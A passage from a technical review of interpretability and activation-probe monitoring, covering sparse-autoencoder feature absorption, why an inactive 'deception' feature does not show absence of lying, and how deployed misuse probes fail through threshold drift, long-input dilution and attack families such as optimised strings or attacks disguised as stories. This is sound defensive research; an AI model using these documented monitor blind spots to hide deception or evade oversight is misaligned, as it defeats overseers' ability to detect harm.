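x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here wᵢ is the vector that detects feature i, dᵢ is the vector of length one that the feature contributes, and bᵢ and c are learned offsets. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises active features. A larger λ gives a sparser description. Some newer designs fix the number of active features instead. In the Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the copies explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

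This objective has no term for concepts. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an infinitely large dictionary could reproduce each activation perfectly with one active feature and still explain nothing. It would just be a list of all the activations.

Real dictionaries move in that direction as they grow, through *feature splitting*. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for all base64 text. Their dictionary of 4,096 features had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. In Sonnet, a single feature for San Francisco became two in a larger dictionary and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the sparsity penalty causes some of this splitting, but thought the model itself makes some of the distinctions. For example, a separate feature for "the" in physics texts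 would let the model predict the next word more sharply.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice, because it leaves holes in a feature that looks general. It happens when one concept implies another, as "snake" implies "starts with S". Suppose the model adds a vector a for every word that starts with S and a perpendicular vector b for "snake", both of length one. The activation for "snake" is then a + b, and for other S words it is a. A dictionary could describe them in two ways:

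| Dictionary | Active on other S words | Active on "snake" | Penalty on "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a, at strength 1 | a and b, each at strength 1 | 2λ |
| a and (a + b)/√2 | a, at strength 1 | (a + b)/√2, at strength 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. The encoder can easily produce this result by computing the first feature as max(0, a·x − b·x), which is 1 for other S words and 0 for "snake". The "starts with S" feature is then inactive on "snake", even though the model represents the word's first letter in the same linear way as for every other S word.

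### What a small gap does to an absence claim

Karvonen and colleagues illustrate absorption with a "starts with S" feature that is active on 95% of words starting with S and inactive on an arbitrary 5%. These figures are illustrative, not a measured average. Suppose a deception feature were likewise inactive on 5% of deceptive replies, and active on 1% of honest ones. If a reply had a 10% chance of being deceptive, finding the feature inactive would lower that chance to about 0.6%.

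That calculation is right for a reply drawn at random. If the misses were independent, the feature would miss three lies in a row only once in 8,000 cases. But absorption makes the feature miss the same kind of case every time. If the missing 5% were lies about insurance claims, an inactive feature on a reply about insurance would leave the chance of deception at about 10%, and the model could tell a thousand such lies without activating the feature.

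The overseer would not know which kind of lie the deception feature missed. The feature that had absorbed those lies might be labeled "insurance claims", so a search for "deception" would not find it. Testing the deception feature on known lies can help reveal the gap. If it misses 5% of lies, a random sample of 59 from the same mixture has a 95% chance of including at least one that it misses. But this only works for kinds of lie the overseer can already collect, and the overseer wanted a dictionary in order to detect unfamiliar kinds.

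Automated labelling doesn't solve the problem either. In the usual test, a language model describes a feature and then predicts which texts in a mix of activating texts and random control texts will activate it. If deception is rare in the random texts, a feature that misses some kinds of deception can still get an excellent score.

### Concepts without a feature

Some concepts have no feature of their own, even in a very large dictionary. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million features. About 65% of those features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

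Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it appeared in text. As a rule of thumb, a dictionary with N live features was more likely than not to include a concept that appeared at least once every N tokens. A dictionary would need about a billion live features to reach the same odds for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The researchers thought they might be orders of magnitude short of a full list, and that finding every feature with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model did. The dictionaries were also trained on text without any conversations in Sonnet's chat format, where a developer would most want to find deception.

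An activation can contain information about a concept even when the dictionary has no feature for it. For example, the features "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City. This helps people understand the model, because two general features can replace a specific one. But it also makes a dangerous concept harder to rule out, because a combination of harmless-looking features could express it. The concept could also lie in the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

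### Dictionaries that differ between runs

If a dictionary listed the model's own concepts, a second dictionary should list roughly the same ones. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training dictionaries on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and comparing each with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired features one to one, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

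For Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Training tokens | Shared features, standard design | Shared features, fixed average number active |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

Dictionaries with much smaller budgets made copies nearly as accurate as the reference dictionary's, so accurate copying doesn't show that two dictionaries contain the same features. Even at 5 million tokens, the two pairings agreed on a partner for most features, but a feature and its partner could have very different meanings. One feature described as medical words, particularly about cancer and other diseases, had a partner described as mathematical expressions, code and formatting.

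These runs differed in the amount of data, so undertraining may partly explain the low figures. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose in which dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points also learned substantially different features. They also cite a more reassuring study, which found that the unstable features carry little information and cluster in subspaces that recur from run to run.

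If different training runs recover the same subspace but not the same features, a claim that a concept is present can refer to the subspace. A claim that the concept is absent remains fragile if it is based on one feature, because another run might divide the same subspace differently and produce a feature that misses different cases. Training on more data didn't reliably reduce absorption, and dictionaries trained on less data often had less absorption than the reference dictionary.

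### Steering one feature moves other concepts

Changing a feature can affect several concepts even if the feature responds to only one. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and subject area were known. Most features responded to only one of these properties, but a classifier generally needed about ten features to predict a property as well as it could.

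They then took the feature that correlated best with each label, such as "past tense" or "science", and set it to five times its highest normal value. Probes on the model's last layer measured how far each label moved. The selectivity score was

change in the target label / total change in labels for other properties.

Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across two small models and three kinds of autoencoder. At 0.25, the seven to nine other labels together move four times as far as the target label, so each moves about half as far as the target on average.

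When the researchers steered two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. The features didn't interfere with each other, but each had side effects, so showing that two features act separately doesn't show that either controls only one concept. The experiment used artificial sentences and strong steering, and the best features were much more selective than the average. Still, the result counts against any claim that switching off a "deception" feature changes only deception.

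*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2025) reports a comparison more favourable to sparse features. Of the 80 most active coordinates in Gemma 2 2B's activations for each of four parts of speech, about 38% were common to all four, compared with about 18% for sparse features. Weakening each feature only in the range of values typical of a concept also removed that concept more precisely than doing the same to raw coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. Setting values to zero worked better on features in only 19 of 40, so the gain in precision depended on the gentler edit.

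### Plain probes do as well or better

Sparse features might still be worth using if they detected dangerous behaviour better than an ordinary probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested sparse features as detectors on 113 classification datasets. They concentrated on conditions in which meaningful features ought to help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a change in the kind of text. Probes on sparse features outperformed standard methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not reliably improve the results.

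*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Google DeepMind, 2025) tested how well probes detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A probe on a single sparse feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probes on unfamiliar prompts. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

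The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. This probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the reconstructions had lost some of the information about harmful intent. No choice of features from that dictionary could have recovered it. This is a bigger problem for an absence claim than a badly chosen feature, because even someone who interpreted every feature correctly could miss something that a simple probe on the original activations detects.

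Mueller and colleagues likewise found that probes identified their four properties much better than sparse features did, unless two properties almost always occurred together in the training data. Karvonen and colleagues report that simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders on several tasks in their benchmark.

The comparison is less one-sided when examples are scarce. In a few case studies on Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues subtracted the activations for one or a few negative examples from those for positive ones. The resulting directions were uninterpretable, and most failed to steer the model even when the matching feature succeeded.

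### Finding concepts nobody labelled

Researchers have to name a concept before they can probe for it, but a dictionary can also reveal concepts they weren't looking for. For example, Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it answered that it had, although it cannot do this. They noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When they set this feature to twice its maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget it.

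Few researchers would have thought to train a probe for inner conflict to study this behaviour. Even an incomplete dictionary can be useful in this way, because a single surprising feature can give a team a hypothesis to test with labelled examples and an ordinary probe.

Better training can also reduce absorption. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures. A design called Matryoshka did best on absorption and on several tests of whether features separate concepts, although it copied activations slightly less accurately. Its advantage grew with dictionary size. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, in which a small group of features has to copy the activation by itself before a larger group adds detail. In the "snake" example, if the first group contains only a, leaving it inactive on "snake" gives a squared error of 2, while activating it gives an error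 of 1. Training therefore favors keeping the general feature active. However, lower absorption on a spelling test doesn't guarantee that a deception feature has no gaps.

### Whether neurons are cleaner than features suggested

New evidence casts doubt on whether dictionaries are needed at all. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most individual neurons can be understood directly. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

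These findings need not conflict with the overlap that Fereidouni and colleagues measured between coordinates of a layer's hidden state, because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. "Neuron" more often means a unit inside a layer with its own activation function, and the axes of such units are not arbitrary because the function applies to each unit separately. The neuron that responded to both citations and Korean was a unit of this kind, but its model had only 512 of them, which made it more likely that unrelated concepts would share a unit.

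Working with neurons would avoid some of the problems with dictionaries. Neurons are already part of the model, so they don't change between dictionary training runs, no sparsity penalty causes absorption, and there is no reconstruction error. An auditor could also list every neuron, which nobody can do for sparse features.

But a complete list of neurons can still leave out concepts. Even if each neuron has one main job, fifty neurons could each respond to a different kind of deception, with none covering the whole concept. Mueller and colleagues found this pattern in sparse features. Most features responded to one property, but each property needed about ten features. Superposition is another reason for doubt, because a layer with 10,000 neurons that represents a million concepts cannot have a separate neuron for each.

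A neuron with one "main" job may also have minor ones, and the estimate implies that about 10% of neurons have no single main job. Anthropic's result is about what a neuron contributes at one time, so by itself it doesn't rule out a neuron having different jobs on different inputs. Cleaner neurons would make it easier to explain what an active neuron is doing, but an inactive neuron still wouldn't be good evidence that a concept is absent.

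### What a developer can claim

An active feature can be evidence that a concept is present once someone has checked the feature's label on new texts, including texts that separate the concept from what usually appears with it. For a "deception" feature, obvious test cases are discussions of lying, fiction about liars and warnings against fraud. *The Secret Agenda* showed that features with "deception" in their labels can fail such tests. A claim that the feature affects behaviour also requires intervening on the feature and measuring the side effects.

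An inactive feature supports only a claim with a measured miss rate, such as "this feature was active on 95% of the known lies of each of these six kinds". Reporting each kind separately reveals any kind the feature often misses, which an overall average would hide. A feature used this way serves the same purpose as a linear probe, so the developer should compare it with a probe trained on the same examples.

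For the full list, a developer can say which dangerous concepts a search of a particular dictionary found and which it did not. Failing to find a concept doesn't establish that the model lacks it, because the concept can be too rare to have a feature in the dictionary, spread over several features, or absorbed into a feature with a harmless label.

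## Monitoring a deployed model with probes

A probe that misses some cases can still be worth running on everything a model does. AI companies now run probes on live traffic to catch people who misuse their models, for example to prepare cyberattacks. A developer who does this typically claims that the probe catches a stated share of harmful exchanges at a stated false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless exchanges it flags by mistake. (An exchange is a user's prompt and the model's reply.)

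This is a presence claim with measured error rates, so it doesn't require orthogonality or monosemanticity. If the direction for harm overlaps with the direction for medicine, some medical questions will trigger false alarms, but the measured false-alarm rate already includes them. The claim does require constancy, meaning that the same direction and threshold must work on all the traffic the monitor will see.

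### From a threshold to a number of alarms

Suppose harmless and harmful exchanges have bell-shaped scores with a spread of 1, and their means are D = 3 apart. To flag 1% of harmless exchanges, the threshold has to be 2.33 above the harmless mean. The probe then catches

Φ(3 − 2.33) = 0.75

of the harmful ones. If the probe's direction is 60 degrees off, the gap shrinks to 1.5, as with any tilted probe, and the share caught falls to Φ(1.5 − 2.33) = 0.20. The AUROC falls only from 0.98 to 0.86, so it hides most of the loss.

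The threshold can also fail while the probe's direction is still right. If scores on harmless traffic drift upwards by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1 − Φ(2.33 − 0.5) = 3.4%.

Harmful exchanges are rare, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a million exchanges contain 100 harmful ones. The well-aligned probe catches 75 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 134 is real. After the drift, about one in 450 is real. Even before the drift, raising the threshold until half the alarms were real would cut the share of harmful exchanges caught to about 11%.

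A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as a step or a whole task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per step will flag 40% of harmless ten-step tasks if the steps are independent, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. A rate measured on single messages can badly understate how often the monitor interrupts an AI agent's work.

### Why a correlate can be enough

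A monitor built on a direction that tracks alarming words rather than danger helps as long as dangerous requests contain more of those words than harmless ones do. It would still be wrong to claim that the direction is how the model represents danger.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the researchers removed those that could be classified by a few giveaway words. The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, including medical notes and tool use. But the best probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

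This probe is a useful filter, although it describes poorly how the model represents high stakes. It is far from sufficient by itself. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best monitor that read the text caught 55%.

The correlation between a probe's score and the behavior it monitors has to last through deployment, because the developer chooses the probe's direction and threshold before the traffic arrives. A researcher explaining a model, by contrast, can refit the direction in each new context.

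### Thresholds that do not transfer

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors on four open chat models. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from two collections of real users' messages. Linear probes flagged 12% to 26% of these prompts.

Resetting the thresholds using real users' prompts brought the false-alarm rates back to between 3% and 5%. But the average share of attacks caught fell from 95% to 71% on Llama 2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. The earlier shares were high partly because the thresholds were too low for real traffic.

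With thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate, the probes caught between 19% and 42% of attacks on average, despite average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.95. If the scores for attacks and non-attacks followed bell curves of equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch 50% of attacks at that threshold. The Llama 2 probe had that AUROC but caught 36%. It caught none of the attacks in one family, which adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request.

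Drift can also make a monitor fire less often. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a threshold for a memorisation probe so that it would fire on 10% of one source of text. The probe then fired on 12.7% of positions in chat instructions but only 3.8% in number-heavy answers. It may be missing more memorisation where it fires less often, even though an overseer might welcome fewer alarms.

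In Gao's most striking case, the task was to predict whether an agent would follow malicious instructions it had read in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, missed all 38 cases in which the agent followed them. Two other monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20% at thresholds meant to give 10%. The test was small and covered one model and one type of attack.

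Setting a strict threshold also takes many harmless examples. If a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among a set of harmless cases, the same arithmetic as for missed lies shows that the developer needs 59 cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, and 299 for a rate of at most 1%. The cases have to be independent and come from the traffic that will be monitored. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 harmless cases available, so no threshold qualified, and the false-alarm rate was zero only because the monitor raised no alarms at all.

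### Pooling scores over a long input

A probe scores every token, and the monitor has to combine these scores into one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show how much this step matters. Their probes use activations from a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all short, while the long harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Most of the added length was code.

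| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
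| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens fails on long inputs because the other tokens dilute the signal. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens, each scoring 3 points above the rest, it raises the average by 0.3 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but by only 0.0003 in one of 900,000.

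Taking the highest score avoids dilution but gives a long prompt more chances to set off a false alarm. If each ten-token window of harmless text independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would set off a false alarm 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 8.6% of the time. The moving-average probe has this problem on long prompts. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about computer security.

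The attention probe passes each activation through a small neural network and then applies learned weights to the tokens. The selected probe does the same within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window score. It handled long inputs nearly as well as the attention probe trained on them, but it didn't need long training examples, which had made training 22 times as expensive. Neither probe is linear, and a monitor can use any classifier that works, whatever the shape of the concept's representation.

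The linear probes may have performed poorly partly because the training setup was tuned for larger probes. That wouldn't explain why the miss rate rose from 13.7% to 99.1% when only the inputs changed.

The best way to pool across tokens depends on where in the text the evidence is. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results by averaging over all tokens, with or without learned weights, because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on its whole context. Probes that read only the last token consistently did badly.

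These results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, but they support catch rates only for attacks like those tested. The selected probe missed about 9% of short attacks in the test set and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts.

### Training on more kinds of harm

More varied training data can improve a probe's direction, and even a little data from the setting where the probe will run can help. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes noticeably with 32 labelled examples from the target datasets. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best text monitor that relied on a prompt alone, although the text monitors didn't get the same extra training.

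Adding examples of one attack to a detector can make it worse at detecting others. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector that compares each prompt with a bank of harmless and harmful reference prompts. When they replaced some of the harmful references with examples of the optimised-text attack, detection of that attack on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of that attack from 44% to 32% and of the others from 47% to 10%. Developers therefore need to retest a detector on every family of attack after adding examples of one.

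AI agents can cause a kind of harm that may be missing from the data used to train message filters. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) distinguishes harmful content, which is visible in a message, from unsafe tool use, which depends on whether an action fits its context. For example, an agent might pay an invoice that the user only asked it to review, without writing anything harmful.

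One experiment isolated unsafe tool use by comparing pairs of transcripts that were identical except for the description of the tool the agent called. The outputs of three guard models (separate models that label text as safe or unsafe) did not distinguish the two transcripts in each pair, but a direction in the guard models' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for harmful content, and each worked less well on the other kind of harm. A probe trained only on harmful content can therefore miss unsafe tool use.

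A single linear probe trained on six agent-safety datasets covered both kinds. Its macro-F1 was 80.7 out of 100, against 62.3 for the best guard model. (Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each class, then averages the classes.) When the researchers left each dataset out of training in turn, the probe's average fell to 62.6, barely above the best guard's 61.1. A version that combines layers fell from 86.2 to 65.7. Training on varied data helped mainly with kinds of data the probe had already seen. About 42% of the transcripts were unsafe, so these scores are also a poor guide to false alarms on traffic where harm is rare.

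### Several probes or one

When different harms have different directions, a developer can train one probe for all of them or a separate probe for each. Suppose two harms have perpendicular directions, each with D = 3 and equal noise in every direction. A joint probe halfway between them has a gap of 3/√2 = 2.12 for each harm, so at 1% false alarms it catches Φ(2.12 − 2.33) = 42% of each. With two separate probes, keeping the total false-alarm rate at about 1% means allowing each probe 0.5%. This raises their thresholds to 2.58, but together they still catch about 67% of each harm.

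The advantage of separate probes grows with the number of harms. With fourteen perpendicular directions, a joint probe catches about 6%, while separate probes catch about 43%. Real harms probably share part of their direction, which would make the joint probe perform much better. Separate probes also need stricter thresholds, because fourteen independent probes that each flagged 1% of harmless exchanges would together flag 13%.

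Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, replaced the single boundary with several. Their classifier treats an activation as safe only if its features z satisfy

φₖ·z ≤ ξₖ

for every boundary k, where φₖ is a direction and ξₖ a threshold. Crossing any one boundary raises an alarm. Using features from a sparse autoencoder on Qwen3.5 9B, two boundaries were the best number for 12 of 14 categories of harm, mostly with accuracies of 96% to 99%. They also tried cones, which flag activations within a learned angle of a direction. Cones did slightly better than flat boundaries in a combined model for all 14 categories.

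The combined model with 36 flat boundaries missed 5.2% of harmful cases and flagged 6.8% of harmless ones, or 68,000 false alarms per million harmless exchanges. The test data came from the same collection as the training data, so the result shows that several boundaries can fit known harms, but not that they would still work if the traffic changed. In a separate test on a smaller model, flat boundaries raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but lowered the share of helpful requests allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%.

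### Adding a monitor that reads text

The many false alarms are easier to handle if the probe only selects exchanges for a better monitor to check. If the threshold of the earlier probe with D = 3 is lowered until it flags 5% of harmless exchanges, it catches 91 of the 100 harmful exchanges in a million and passes on about 50,000 harmless ones. If a second monitor then reads the text of these exchanges, recognises 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the two together catch 82 harmful exchanges and raise about 500 false alarms. About one alarm in seven is then real.

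This works only if the monitors make different mistakes. If they tend to make mistakes on the same exchanges, and the text monitor also flags 10% of the probe's false alarms, 5,000 false alarms remain and only one alarm in 62 is real.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's use of a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of Claude as it writes, to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Training averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't get an exchange flagged. It also gives more weight to the places where the probe's scores are highest. Because each label covers a whole exchange, the probe would otherwise learn to give high scores to harmless openings that happen to precede harmful text.

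When the probe's score is high enough, the system runs a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 on the exchange and combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. False alarms therefore affected at most 0.05% of traffic.

We can't tell from the trial what share of harmful exchanges the system caught, because nobody knows how many it missed. The evidence on misses comes from people paid to attack the system, who found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours. They found no method that worked on all eight target questions. This is strong evidence that the system protects against skilled attackers, but the number of weaknesses found per attempt doesn't measure the share of harmful exchanges it catches.

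Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether the monitors make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. The researchers chose each combination's weights on the test data, so the reported gains may be too high, but the probe and text classifier did almost as well with equal weights.

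Kramár and colleagues ran a probe on every prompt and sent the 8% on which it was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the error ranges overlapped, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as having Flash read every prompt. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, a simple filter for improbable text caught every example of the optimised-text attack on three of the four models, even with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught few other attacks, so it is a poor monitor alone but a good addition to a probe.

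Adding a probe to a text monitor doesn't always improve detection. On McKenzie and colleagues' task, Gao found that adding activations to a simple text monitor raised the share of cases caught from 38% to 64%, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms. Adding them didn't help on the test with malicious instructions in tool output.

### Rechecking after a change

Resetting the threshold on current traffic takes the least work of these remedies because it needs almost no labels. When harm is rare, the share of exchanges flagged nearly equals the false-alarm rate. In 10,000 exchanges, a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate should raise about 100 alarms, give or take about 10. After the half-point drift, it would raise about 340, and the overseer would notice at once.

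Resetting the threshold restores the false-alarm rate but may not restore the share of harmful cases caught. If the harmful scores rose as much as the harmless ones, the probe catches 75% again. If only the harmless scores rose, the gap has shrunk to 2.5, and the probe catches 57%.

A fall in the share of harmful exchanges caught barely changes the number of alarms. If the share dropped from 75% to 20%, a million exchanges would produce about 10,020 alarms instead of 10,075, well within normal variation. Labelling a random sample of 1,000 exchanges won't reveal the drop either, since the sample would contain no harmful ones about 90% of the time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a way to use fewer human labels by combining them with labels from a language model. The method detected a decline in a model's question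 answering sooner while keeping false warnings below their target rate. But that test tracked ordinary errors, which are much more common than attacks.

The overseer therefore has to send known attacks through the monitor. Twenty would usually be enough to distinguish a probe that catches 75% of them (about 15) from one that catches 20% (about four). Each kind of harm needs its own set of attacks, in short and long versions, and the overseer has to add new attacks as people invent them.

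After any model update, the developer should repeat the whole test, rerunning the known attacks and resetting the threshold before relying on the old rates. The probe was fitted to one model's activations, and further training can move a direction, as it did for sycophantic lies, or shift the scores along it. Training a model against a probe can also change what the probe measures. If the probe no longer separates the attacks from ordinary traffic, the developer should refit it. A second monitor that uses only text can keep working in the meantime, because it doesn't depend on the updated model's activations.
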